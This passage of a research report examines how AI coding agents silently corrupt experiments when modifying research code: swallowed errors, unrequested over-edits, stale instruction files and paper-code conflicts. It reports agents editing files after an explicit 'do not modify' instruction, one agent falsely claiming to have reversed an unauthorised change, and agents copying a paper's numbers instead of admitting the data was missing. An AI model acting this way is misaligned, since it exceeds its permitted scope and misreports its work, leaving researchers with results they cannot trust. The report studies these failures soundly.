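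Logic errors, in which the code carries out the wrong procedure, outnumbered wrong values by about two to one. A wrong value is a mistaken index, hyperparameter or file path in an otherwise correct procedure. Python stops with an error if the code reads item 501 of a 500-item list, but if the code reads item 41 instead of item 40, the run continues with the wrong item.

The researchers also rated how hard each error would be to fix. Sixteen needed a small local change, four needed new logic in one place, and four needed a revision of the whole edit. These ratings cover only the work that remains once someone has found the cause. The researchers knew from the reference solutions that each result was wrong, but even the experts who had written those solutions could not always find the cause. A researcher without a reference solution may not realize the result is wrong, and so may never look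 for the cause.

Many of the medium and hard errors came from over-editing, including incorrect exception handling and changes to flags and prompts unrelated to the request.

### Do stronger models make more silent errors?

Edwards and colleagues say that better models produced more implicit errors, with 6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Their per-task results support a weaker version of this claim. These results give the share of runs that finished and the share that were correct, which is enough to sort each agent's 60 no-hint runs into unfinished, finished but wrong, and correct.

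| Model in OpenHands | Did not finish | Finished, wrong result | Finished, right result | Share of finished runs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | 11 | 16 | 41% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19 | 21 | 20 | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 21 | 16 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 48% |

The paper records Opus 4.5's three correct instruction-tuning runs as unfinished, and the row for Opus 4.5 follows the paper. Counting them as finished would lower the model's share of wrong runs to 44%.

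The counts for the two Claude Sonnet models, 11 and 21, differ from the researchers' 6 and 24, and the paper doesn't explain why. One passage in its appendix describes averages over three runs instead of five, so the smaller count may come from an earlier round of the experiment. The difficulty ratings have a similar problem. They cover 24 errors from two agents, but the per-task results list 42 for the same two. The two-to-one ratio and the ratings are therefore only a rough guide.

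Claude 4 Sonnet produced almost twice as many wrong results as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mainly because it crashed less often. If 41% of its finished runs had been wrong, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have had about 17 wrong results, which accounts for six of the ten extra errors. Its actual rate was 51%, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. Ten of its wrong results also came from three tasks on which every Claude 3.7 Sonnet run crashed.

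Models that crash less can therefore make more silent errors, even if their judgement does not get worse. Opus 4.5 crashed least and did no worse on its finished runs than the other two newer models, so there is no sign that finished runs are steadily getting worse. But around half of the finished runs from all three were wrong, so finishing without a crash is very weak evidence that an experiment is correct. On CheckEval, a task about learning how to weight an AI judge's answers, these three models finished 14 of 15 runs and got none right.

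These figures are upper limits on silent deviations, because the results do not show whether an agent mentioned the problem in its closing message.

### Changes that never take effect

Some of the wrong results came from edits that had no effect. One RExBench task extends a study of whether language models can learn artificial languages. The agent has to compare training on ordinary English with training on English altered by rules that no known language has. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 both wrote code that worked on each sentence's parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and both misused a tree class from the language-processing library NLTK. This raised an error, but the agents had wrapped the code in an exception handler that returned the original paper's parse tree if anything failed, so the script continued with the old trees. The reference solution takes about four hours on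 a GPU, so a researcher could spend that long training on the wrong data.

In the other case, GPT-5 used the radon library, which measures a program's complexity by counting the independent paths through it. The agent's code searched incorrectly for a function in radon's output, found nothing, and used a default of 0.0. Even a function with no branches has a complexity of 1, so 0.0 was not a possible measurement, but the rest of the code accepted it. The final numbers were identical to the original paper's, probably because every program got the same complexity, so the new measure could not change anything.

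Either patch could look careful to a reviewer because it contains the requested step and a safeguard in case that step fails. Nothing in the code shows that the safeguard runs every time. The second case produced no error that a log could have recorded.

An edit can also fail to take effect because nothing calls the new code. *FML-bench* reports that AIDE, one of the agents it tested, sometimes wrote new classes but never connected them to the code that ran. On two of the benchmark's eight problems, AIDE's best score equalled the baseline to four decimal places with both of the models tested. Code that never ran would explain this, although an agent that failed to improve on the baseline might have received the same score. AIDE could revise only one file, and connecting a new component to a research repository usually requires editing several. A 2026 follow-up to *FML-bench* sorts agents'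 edits into categories that include "no meaningful change".

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) suggests that such code also turns up outside benchmarks. It describes a system in which one agent writes training scripts and another corrects them before they run. On its first use, the correcting agent found 14 hidden bugs in one pass. Three were layers that did nothing or computations repeated unnecessarily, and two were in how the script divided data among GPUs. Repeated computation only wastes time, but a researcher who adds a layer that does nothing because of a bug will conclude that the layer does not help.

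In the message classifier example, a researcher can reach this conclusion even when the agent connects the new code to the training script. The agent writes the class-weighted loss correctly, makes the script choose the loss based on a setting called "loss", and adds the line "loss: weighted" to the configuration file.

The repository's configuration loader drops any setting that is not on a fixed list, without a warning, and "loss" is not on the list. The training script therefore uses the default, which is the old loss function. The loss falls during training, as it would in any healthy run, and the script prints 80.0% at the end.

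The researcher looks at the patch and finds a correct weighted loss, a setting that selects it, and a score equal to the baseline. The true result is a gain of 2.0 points, but the researcher would naturally conclude that weighting does not help. Negative results also get less scrutiny than surprising gains, so the researcher will probably drop the idea.

An exact match with the baseline is a clue, but it doesn't always appear. If the new run uses a different random seed, or the GPU's arithmetic varies slightly between runs, the score may come out at 79.8% or 80.3% and look like an independent measurement.

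A fallback that applies to only some of the data is even harder to notice. Suppose the researcher wants all text converted to lower case before classification, but the agent's function returns the original message whenever that message contains a character it cannot process. If this happens for 40% of messages, the experiment tests the change on only the other 60%. The measured effect will probably be smaller than the true one, and the score will not look suspicious.

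*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using agents in mathematics and machine learning, warns that a crash can lead to the same false conclusion, though it at least gives a researcher something to investigate. In one case, a method ran out of memory and the agent reported that it "doesn't scale". The code was building a large matrix it did not need, and once that was fixed, the method clearly beat the baseline.

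### Changes that nobody requested

Other runs went wrong through over-editing. On the Re-reading task, which tests a prompting method on arithmetic problems, Claude 4 Sonnet changed a metadata field in a configuration file. Metadata usually only describes a file's contents, but one of the experiment's settings used this field as part of the model's input, so the agent had in effect modified the prompt.

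On VariErr-NLI, the task about annotation errors, GPT-5 changed the path of an output file. The evaluation scripts could not find the results to score them, which the benchmark counted as a failure. In a working repository, the old path might still hold the results of an earlier run, and a script that read them would report the old score for the new experiment. Waks and Glocker gave folder paths as an example of harmless settings. That is usually fair, but whether a path is harmless depends on which code reads it.

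Both agents were instructed to change only what was specified. Edwards and colleagues conclude that such an instruction is not enough. Their experiment cannot show whether it helped, because both agents received it.

Agents sometimes violate explicit instructions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures in coding assistants, describes an agent that changed core configuration files after a user told it "Do NOT modify any existing code". The system then failed to start, which at least exposed the edit. In another incident, an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not.

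In the classifier example, suppose that the weighted loss works and the agent also changes the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. It might do this because the larger loss weights make training less steady. The score is 83.0%, and the researcher compares it with the baseline of 80.0%.

| | Old loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original learning rate | 80.0% | 82.0% |
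| Changed learning rate | 81.0% | 83.0% |

Weighting adds 2.0 points in both rows, and the new learning rate adds 1.0 point in both columns. But the researcher has only the top-left and bottom-right figures, so all 3.0 points seem to come from weighting. The result is positive, as expected, so the researcher has no obvious reason to run the other two experiments.

This error is harder to notice than the ignored setting and arguably worse, because an exaggerated gain is likely to end up in a paper, where other researchers will compare their own methods with it. *The Agentic Researcher* tells agents to change exactly one thing per experiment, because after a success they are often tempted to combine the successful change with a new idea in the next run. An agent that does this at least knows it is testing a new idea, but one that adjusts the learning rate to keep training stable may regard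 the adjustment as part of the requested work and leave it out of its report.

### How common are unrequested edits?

No study seems to have counted unrequested edits across many research repositories, though several have counted them in software repair, where the correct change is easier to establish.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to plant bugs in correct programs and keeps only the bugs that make the tests fail. Because the bugs are planted, the lines that need repair are known. The benchmark measures precision, the share of a model's edited lines that were needed, and recall, the share of bugs the model fixed. If a model repairs a one-line bug by rewriting ten lines, its precision is 10% under the strictest version of the measure. The published scores are more lenient, allowing one or two extra lines per bug.

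The table shows some results on 484 programs with multi-line bugs, almost half of them from real repositories. Every model had instructions to make minimal edits.

| Model | Programs passing all tests | Bugs fixed | Edited lines that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 83.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 83.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 59.1% | 37.1% |

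Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 look equally good on the tests, but about 22% of Gemini's edited lines were unnecessary, compared with 39% of GPT-5.5's. A benchmark that reports only the pass rate would not show this difference, which could matter a great deal to a researcher who wants the rest of an experiment left alone.

Without the instruction to make minimal edits, precision fell for every model tested. On a set of single-line bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell to below 20%. Even with the instruction, the models made many unnecessary edits.

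Letting models retry after a failure raised their pass rates but did not make their edits more precise, even when they could see the tests and error messages. Claude Code was the most precise of the set-ups with test feedback, but only about half of the lines it edited were needed. A failed test often led to another broad rewrite. Letting an agent run experiments may therefore reduce crashes without reducing over-editing.

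The builders inspected a sample of patches by hand. In patches that fixed every bug but edited too much, the most common fault (66.8%) was changing blocks of code that were already correct. Another 9.8% of the edits added redundant checks. In 1.9% of cases, the model fixed a real bug that the builders had missed, so an unrequested edit is occasionally an improvement. Among patches that were partly right but failed the tests, 39.2% fixed every planted bug but introduced a new one.

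### What the extra edits contain

Zhu and colleagues planted small bugs in short functions, then categorized 530 repairs that passed the tests but changed far more than necessary. A repair could fall into more than one category. The last column applies each category to the message classifier.

| What the model added or changed | Share of large over-edits | Possible effect on the classifier experiment |
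|---|---|---|
| Validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | A new check skips some messages, so the score covers fewer of them |
| The way data moves through the code | 63.2% | Messages reach the model in a different order |
| Outputs or side effects | 34.7% | The function returns a total where later code expects an average |
| Extra features, such as plots | 23.6% | Usually none |
| Backup resources or built-in data | 3.2% | The model trains on sample messages if the real dataset fails to load |

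These shares describe only the largest over-edits, from five leading models, but the most common category is also the one that caused the fallbacks in RExBench. When the researchers checked 100 large repairs by hand, they judged the extra edits unnecessary in 82.3% of the cases they could decide and valid alternative fixes in the rest.

Repository-level evidence is more favourable to agents. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) analysed 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, along with patches by the projects' own developers. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the tests, counting a block as needed if the tests failed without it.

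On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. However, most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%). On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are longer and involve adding features, the figures were 20% for agents and 21% for developers. These tasks are probably more like extending an experiment than bug fixes are.

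How agents compare with developers depends on the test. Goel and colleagues also ran small programs that compared the code's behaviour with and without each block, and counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch. By this standard, agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers on SWE-bench Verified.

The method probably also misses some over-editing, since it keeps or removes each block as a whole. If a model fixes a bug in one line and rewrites the lines around it, the whole rewrite counts as necessary because removing it brings the bug back. The 60-line repair by GPT-5.4 described earlier could pass as a single necessary block. This may explain much of the gap between these results and those for single functions, which are measured by the number of lines or tokens changed.

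The most worrying result for research code is that 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the program did. Some raised errors on inputs the tests did not cover, and others suppressed errors. Roughly one code block in ten therefore changed behaviour without any test requiring it. Such a block may never matter in ordinary software, but an experiment may run it on thousands of examples and average the results.

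Patch size alone is a poor measure of the risk. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shortens finished patches. It cut them from an average of 242% larger than the reference patches to 4% larger, and the shortened patches fixed as many or more issues in almost every setting. Much of the extra material was evidently unnecessary, but a large patch full of tests can leave an experiment unchanged, while changing one metadata field can alter the prompt.

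### Why agents make unrequested edits

Little of the unneeded code that agents write appears to be left over from debugging. Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks (about 4%) while exploring or reproducing a problem, and 83% while writing the fix itself. A language model labelled these steps, and a second model's labels matched on 89% of the distinctions between debugging and other work. Deleting temporary code at the end of a session would therefore remove very little of the unneeded code.

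Memorisation does not explain much either. A model that saw the original program in training might reproduce it instead of repairing the one it was given. The Precise Debugging Benchmark tested this by rewriting the correct programs in a different form before planting bugs, and precision rose by only about three percentage points.

Training is a more plausible cause. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to repair code. When the model was rewarded only for passing tests, its repairs had an average excess edit of 0.189. When the reward also penalised unnecessary changes, the average excess edit fell to 0.050 and the pass rate rose from 73.5% to 78.2%. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports more precise repairs from a reward that accounts for edit size.

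These experiments show that rewarding only correctness does not prevent bulky edits, but they do not show how the leading companies train their models. Training that improves edits to short functions may also not be enough for repositories. When Luo and colleagues tested PRepair and another method designed for single functions, a smaller share of repository-level patches were correct.

Models also seem to treat existing code as suspect. Bugs in slices, which select part of a list, led to the largest excess edits in Zhu and colleagues' study, even though models fixed 87.4% of them. These bugs were often a single wrong character, but models responded as if the surrounding code might be unsafe too. Research code contains many deliberate oddities, such as a slice that drops the first token of every text, and an agent with this tendency could "correct" one while making a requested change nearby.

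This would explain why asking for the original code to be preserved helps. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and settings, and all of them made smaller edits with the instruction. The worst over-editors improved the most. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. More reasoning reduced over-editing in some models and increased it in others.

The way a request states its limits may also matter. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions outside the task, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting configuration that the user had not mentioned. Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt spelled out what it could touch, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed that statement. RExBench gave only a general instruction. A list of the files and settings that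 an agent may change might work better for experiments, but this is only a guess because the two studies measured such different actions.

The ban on running Python in RExBench may have encouraged fallbacks in particular. An agent that cannot run its code cannot check which calls will fail, but it can add an exception handler to keep the script running if one does. The ban cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the agents in Goel and colleagues' study could run their code and still added handlers that suppressed errors.

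More capable models may still leave unneeded code. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more of it (a correlation of −0.59 between the share of tasks solved and the share of code that was needed). SWE-bench Verified showed no clear relationship. Each comparison included only 17 or 18 models, so neither result is much evidence about future ones.

### When the error stays in the repository

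A faulty patch does more damage if the researcher builds the next experiment on it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 chains of three tasks from ordinary Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agents' own.

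Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers' code. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed tests from an earlier task, and only 1.9% of the tasks built on them ended with every test passing. In one sequence of tasks, an agent's code for splitting input into lines failed the hidden tests. The agent reused the faulty logic on the next task and failed again, although it solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

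The disadvantage disappeared when the agents' earlier code passed all of its tests and had not already solved the next task. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better building on their own code than on the developers' code, though the margin of error includes zero. Agent-written code was therefore no harder to build on, provided it had no faults that the tests could detect.

Both errors in the classifier example could persist in this way. If the changed learning rate stays in the configuration file, the next experiment also gains 1.0 point over the published baseline, whatever idea it tests. The ignored setting could cause trouble months later if the researcher decides that weighting does not help but leaves the line "loss: weighted" in the file because it seems to make no difference. If someone then repairs the loader to accept every setting, the weighted loss switches on in every experiment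 that uses the file.

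## What happens when the paper, the documentation and the code disagree?

Even before an agent modifies a repository, the code may not do what the paper describes, or the instructions may describe an older version of the code. The agent then has to follow one source over another, often without knowing that they conflict.

### How published code departs from its paper

Baumgärtner and Gurevych took 42 of their 92 real conflicts from GitHub issues and 50 from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. They counted only conflicts that change the method, which excluded ordinary bugs and default settings that a user can change to match the paper. Some of the repositories were third-party reimplementations.

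The table shows the three types of conflict, with invented examples from the message classifier. The last two shares follow from the breakdown by source.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: the code does something other than what the paper describes | 55% | The paper gives one formula for the class weights and the code uses another |
| Paper omission: the paper leaves out an important step in the code | About 32% | The code discards messages shorter than three words |
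| Code omission: the code lacks a step that the paper describes | About 13% | The paper reports removing duplicates, but the code keeps them |

About half of the conflicts concerned the algorithm or the loss, which researchers often want to extend. In one case, a network multiplies its internal features by one number and adds another. In the paper, both numbers can take any value, but the code first squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1, so it can only shrink the features and shift them upwards. The code runs without an error, and the published results may well have come from this version.

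The scaffold helps when the paper omits a step that the code performs, such as discarding short messages. An agent working in the scaffold discards them automatically, which an agent working from the paper alone would never do. But it could also delete the step while tidying the data code, and nothing in the paper would contradict the change.

Most conflicts probably have innocent causes. Baumgärtner and Gurevych mention papers and code written by different people, text simplified for readability, and code changes that never reached the paper. In *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report case studies of bioinformatics software in which the most common cause was details the authors considered inessential.

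No study seems to have counted these conflicts in a random sample of papers, so it is unclear how common they are. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Dude*, 2026) searched 20 papers they had chosen from two leading conferences, ICML 2025 and ICLR 2026, and confirmed 45 conflicts. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found 129 in another 20 papers, but those papers were in their dataset because they already had at least one.

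Users also report mismatches between papers and code. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gathered 7,553 reproduction problems that users had reported for 1,149 machine learning papers. The largest category, at 52% to 59% depending on the conference, was set-up errors that don't cause a crash. It includes code whose configuration does not match the paper, but also problems such as missing model weights.

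In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had people rerun the code of 36 ICML 2026 spotlight papers. Five people separately tried to reproduce each result, following the paper wherever the code conflicted with it. Of 1,463 published measurements, 1,029 were compatible with the new results and 183 (12.5%) were not, although the code ran. Most of the rest could not be reproduced because of missing files, broken dependencies or faulty code. A mismatch does not prove that the paper and the code conflict, since unstated settings could also cause one.

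### How well models find the conflicts

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models a paper and its code and asked for a list of conflicts. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. Steps missing from the code were the easiest to find, and details missing from the paper were the hardest. A model can check each step in a paper against the code, but code contains many details that no paper would mention, and the model has to work out which of them matter.

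Newer systems do better. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the same 92 conflicts, GPT-5.4 found 58.7% on its own, although a different model judged the answers, so the two studies are not strictly comparable. Their system also uses GPT-5.4 but divides the work among several agents. Some check the code for the paper's claims, and others check the paper for notable choices made in the code. The system found 80.4% of the conflicts, and 93.7% of its reports were correct.

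A simpler division of the work found 75.0%, but about a quarter of its reports were wrong. Its agents treated harmless engineering details as conflicts, or assumed the paper described a more specific method than it did. An agent that made the same mistakes while modifying an experiment could change code that was already correct.

Finding the exact problem is harder than finding the right area. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 in Codex list up to ten problems per repository without running any code. For ICLR 2026 papers, it exactly identified 25.4% of the problems users had reported and came close on another 32.7%.

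In all these tests, the model's only job was to look for problems. An agent with another task would probably notice fewer of them. The agents in FEATUREARC rarely noticed errors in the code they were extending.

### Fixes that changed results

Some inherited flaws are plain bugs, which comparing the code with the paper may not reveal. In *AutoResearch*, Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) replayed 13 real corrections from nine scientific software repositories. For each, they recreated the smallest piece of code that had changed and ran the old and new versions on a small test input. The output changed as documented in all 13 cases, and only one old version is listed as stopping with an error.

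| Repository | What the correction affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (predictions from tables of data) | Predicted probability of one class | 0.700 | 0.206 |
| TabPFN | Input features the model used, out of 12 | 9 | 12 |
| squidpy (spatial data on cells) | *p*-value of a test for spatial patterns | 0.0444 | 0.0209 |
| scvi-tools (gene activity in single cells) | Rows of data left after filtering | 33 | 30 |
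| SAELens (analysis of language models' internals) | Marker that opens a text, when its ID number is 0 | Dropped | Kept |

The change in TabPFN's probability is large enough to reverse a prediction at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but the squidpy test is significant at the 0.05 level in both versions. Kumar and colleagues originally said the squidpy correction moved the result across the 0.05 threshold, and later corrected this claim.

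These replays show that the corrections change outputs, but not how much they would change any published finding. The developers built the test inputs themselves, the scvi-tools case used a substitute table instead of the original file, and no agents took part.

### Preserve, correct or report

An agent that finds a flaw like these can preserve it, correct it, or stop and ask. Suppose a researcher compared several methods using the old version of TabPFN and now asks an agent to add one more dataset. If the agent keeps the old version, the new result is comparable with the others but has the same error. If it installs the corrected version, the new result avoids the error, but the researcher's table mixes two versions of the method. Rerunning everything with the corrected version would solve the problem, but the researcher did not ask for that and may not want to pay for it.

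The right choice depends on whether the request refers to the existing code, the paper, or a question the flaw makes unanswerable.

| Request | Faithful choice |
|---|---|
| Add a component and measure the gain | Preserve the flaw in both runs and report it |
| Implement the method as the paper describes it | Correct the code, report the change, and rerun the baseline before comparing |
| Reproduce the published number | Preserve the code that produced it, and report that it differs from the paper |
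| Measure something the flaw distorts or removes | Stop and ask, or run both versions and label them |

The second and third requests are easy to confuse because a researcher might phrase both as "reproduce this paper". In the squeezed-numbers example, removing the squeezing would follow the paper's method but might move the score away from the published one. An agent asked to reproduce a paper should say which of the two it attempted.

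SAELens shows that preserving a flaw can make code unsuitable for some research questions. Code that drops the marker at the start of a text can't be used to study how a language model treats that marker, though keeping the old behaviour might make little difference to a study of words in the middle of a text. It may not be possible to tell from the code alone whether dropping the marker is a bug or a deliberate choice, which is a reason to report it before fixing it.

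Wang and colleagues' rule for reproduction is to follow the paper's set-up and flag any discrepancy. Their agents also write a guide that records each ambiguity, how they resolved it and which results it affects, and they separate corrections from changes that only make the code run. The rule suits their task because they define the experiment by the paper. An agent that followed it while adding a weighted loss to the classifier would change the baseline without being asked.

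Their model of a result also helps explain when it is safe to preserve a flaw. They write a measured result as *Y* = μ + *D* + ε, where μ is the expected result of the specified experiment, *D* is the shift caused by departing from it, and ε is random variation. Averaging over more random seeds reduces ε but not *D*. So when a researcher compares a modified run with a baseline, the measured gain is the true gain plus the difference between the two runs' shifts, apart from random variation.

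Keeping a flaw preserves comparability only if the requested change does not interact with it. In the classifier example, the duplicate test messages raise the scores of both the baseline and the weighted version by 2.0 points, so the measured gain is correct. A larger model that memorised its training messages would benefit more from the duplicates than the baseline does. If it got all 100 duplicates right but did no better than the baseline on the other messages, it would score 80.2% against the baseline's 80.0%, and the whole gain would come from the flaw.

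Before choosing which source to follow, an agent should also check whether the conflict is real. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation (2026)*, a survey of robot hands, compares papers with their released code and separates true mismatches from cases where the repository lacks the component, the repository is a later generation than the paper, the paper contradicts itself, or the comparison cannot be settled. If the repository is newer, the agent may only need to look for the older version.

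Reporting a disagreement takes little effort, and the agent can do it whatever else it decides to do. If the agent preserves a flaw that inflates a score and doesn't mention it, the researcher may publish that score.

### Instruction files that describe old code

The code can also conflict with the project's own documentation. Many repositories now contain an instruction file for agents, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which describes the project and its conventions. These files easily go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had not changed since they were created.

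One test of how agents respond used 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently followed one convention and the instruction file required another. For example, the code might record progress with Python's logging module while the file required print statements. Each pair of conventions also appeared with the roles reversed, so a model's own preference for one convention could not explain the results. The agents had to add a feature, and the request did not mention conventions.

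Each agent did 80 runs with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and 80 without it. The sentence instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies it found.

| Agent | Choices matching the old file, without the sentence | Choices matching the code, without the sentence | Choices matching the code, with the sentence |
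|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 5.5) | 86.4% | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI (GPT-6 Sol) | 93.9% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Both | 90.1% | 4.2% | 91.4% |

Without the sentence, the agents made different mistakes. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the outdated file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. With the sentence, no agent rewrote existing code, and every run passed the tests.

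In a research repository, these mistakes would have different effects. Suppose an old instruction file for the classifier says that all text is in lower case, but the code had stopped converting it by the time of the baseline run. An agent that follows the file only in its new code could train the weighted version on lower-case text and compare it with a baseline trained on the original text. An agent that rewrites the existing code to match the file would change both versions, so the comparison might be fair but the baseline would no longer match the published one. Few research repositories have tests that would reveal either change.

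Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the sources reach the model. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority so that text hidden in a file cannot take control of the agent. The effect of the sentence fits this explanation, but Xu and Wu did not test it directly, for example by delivering the same outdated text as tool output. If they are right, a README that the agent opens like any other file may carry less weight than CLAUDE.md.

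In Xu and Wu's projects, the file was always the outdated source. Their sentence would be bad advice where the documentation is right and the code is wrong, for example when a README gives the learning rate used in the paper and someone has since changed the default. For research code, the request to list inconsistencies may be the more useful half of the sentence. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs that included this request.

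### Requests to confirm the published result

A researcher can also push an agent towards the paper's numbers. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested this in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), using Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. Ten of the benchmark's 221 tasks were impossible because the necessary data was missing, and the correct answer was to say so.

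In one condition, the agents received the paper and a prompt, supposedly from a principal investigator, that asked them to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the paper's. The table shows how often they correctly reported that the data was missing, averaged over three runs.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and available data | 100% | 100% |
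| The same, plus the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, plus the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents failed, they used numbers from the paper instead. Alizadeh and colleagues describe Claude Code's result as a fall from 100% to 70%, but the result was already down to 63.3% when Claude Code received the paper without the prompt. Access to the published numbers was therefore enough to cause the problem in Claude Code, and there is no sign that the prompt made it worse. The prompt seems to have mattered more for Codex. These differences are based on only ten tasks and three runs.

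The same prompt slightly raised Claude Code's overall accuracy and considerably raised Codex's, mainly because Codex gave up less often. But the other 211 tasks included only results that people had already reproduced exactly. On those tasks, an agent that copied a number from the paper would score the same as one that computed it, so copying could explain some of the improvement.

The benchmark also has no tasks where the code runs but produces a different number from the paper. In that situation, an agent under pressure to confirm the paper might try different settings until the numbers matched. The researchers describe this danger but did not measure it. Researchers extending published code may be safer asking the agent what the unmodified code produces than asking it to confirm the published baseline.

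### Benchmarks with mostly sound repositories

The main benchmarks for modifying research code provide little evidence about these disagreements, because their builders chose repositories that worked. SUPER's experts kept only solutions whose results they could repeat, and LMR-Bench includes only papers whose official code still ran. Edwards and colleagues applied the strictest check for RExBench, first confirming that the original code reproduced the paper's results.

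These rules make scoring possible, but they exclude much of the code researchers would give an agent. Li and colleagues note that earlier reproducibility datasets tend to include only papers with high-quality code and data. Wang and colleagues' figures suggest how much such a rule can remove. They excluded 434 of their 1,463 measurements (29.7%) from their tests of agents because the results did not reproduce, the code did not run or the necessary resources were unavailable.

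Code can reproduce a paper's number without following the paper's method, because the original experiments may have been run with the same flawed code. Some of the scaffolds in RExBench could therefore contain conflicts between paper and code that nobody noticed, and the reference solutions would inherit them. An agent that corrected such a flaw could fail the task even if it disclosed the change, while an agent that never noticed the flaw could pass.

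## Does starting from existing code produce fewer silent deviations than starting from nothing?

An agent that modifies a published repository inherits its flaws, but an agent that starts from the paper alone must make every decision the original researchers made, often without knowing what they chose. The better starting point depends on how often each kind of agent deviates from the requested experiment and how often readers notice.

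### Decisions the scaffold has already made

Adding a weighted loss to the message classifier's scaffold takes perhaps two decisions, while writing the whole experiment from the paper might take twenty. An agent that makes each decision correctly 95% of the time would get the whole experiment right in about 90% of attempts with two decisions and about 36% with twenty.

Papers leave many implementation decisions open, though these decisions vary in difficulty and some depend on others. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce social science results without the original code. Most errors came from papers that did not fully specify their methods, and fewer came from agents misreading or ignoring the description. The original code would have supplied many of the missing details.

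Code can also fill gaps in a machine learning paper. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compares agents given a paper's PDF and code repository with agents given the same research in a structured format designed for agents. The structured format usually led to higher scores, but on two papers with good, runnable training scripts, the agents with the PDF and code scored about two points higher. The researchers think the scripts partly made up for what the PDF left out. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two papers and the score differences are small.

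Agents that write code from scratch can also make silent deviations. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes generated repositories that pass quick tests and may print plausible results, but replace the target paper's algorithm with an ordinary training loop or use a different loss.

### Errors that existing files make possible

An agent that modifies existing classifier code can accidentally leave the published loss in use, and its experiment will still finish. This error isn't possible when an agent writes the classifier from scratch.

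Other files in a project can hide mistakes in a similar way. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós et al., 2026) describes an agent that was translating an analysis from R into Python. Its script crashed because it had not loaded the data. The agent fixed this by loading data_clean, although the R script used data_clean_5pct. Both files were in the folder, so the script ran and led to the wrong conclusion. If the folder had held only the correct file, the script would have crashed again and the agent would probably have found its mistake.

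The two approaches also tend to get different numbers wrong. Suppose a classifier's true scores are 80.0% with the old loss, as published, and 82.0% with a weighted loss. An agent that writes the classifier from scratch but splits the data differently from the paper might get 77.0% and 79.0%. Both scores are 3 points too low, but the gain of 2.0 points is right. An agent that edits the existing code but leaves the old loss in use reproduces the published 80.0% exactly and wrongly reports no gain. Errors in from-scratch code do not always cancel, because an agent that trains its own baseline badly may make the new method look better than it is.

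### The same agent with and without the code

Nguyen and colleagues ran the closest controlled comparison. Their benchmark has 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data, where 20 held up and 19 failed. A GPT-5 agent planned a test of each claim, ran it on the new data and judged whether the claim held up. The agent had human-written analysis code in one condition and wrote its own in the other.

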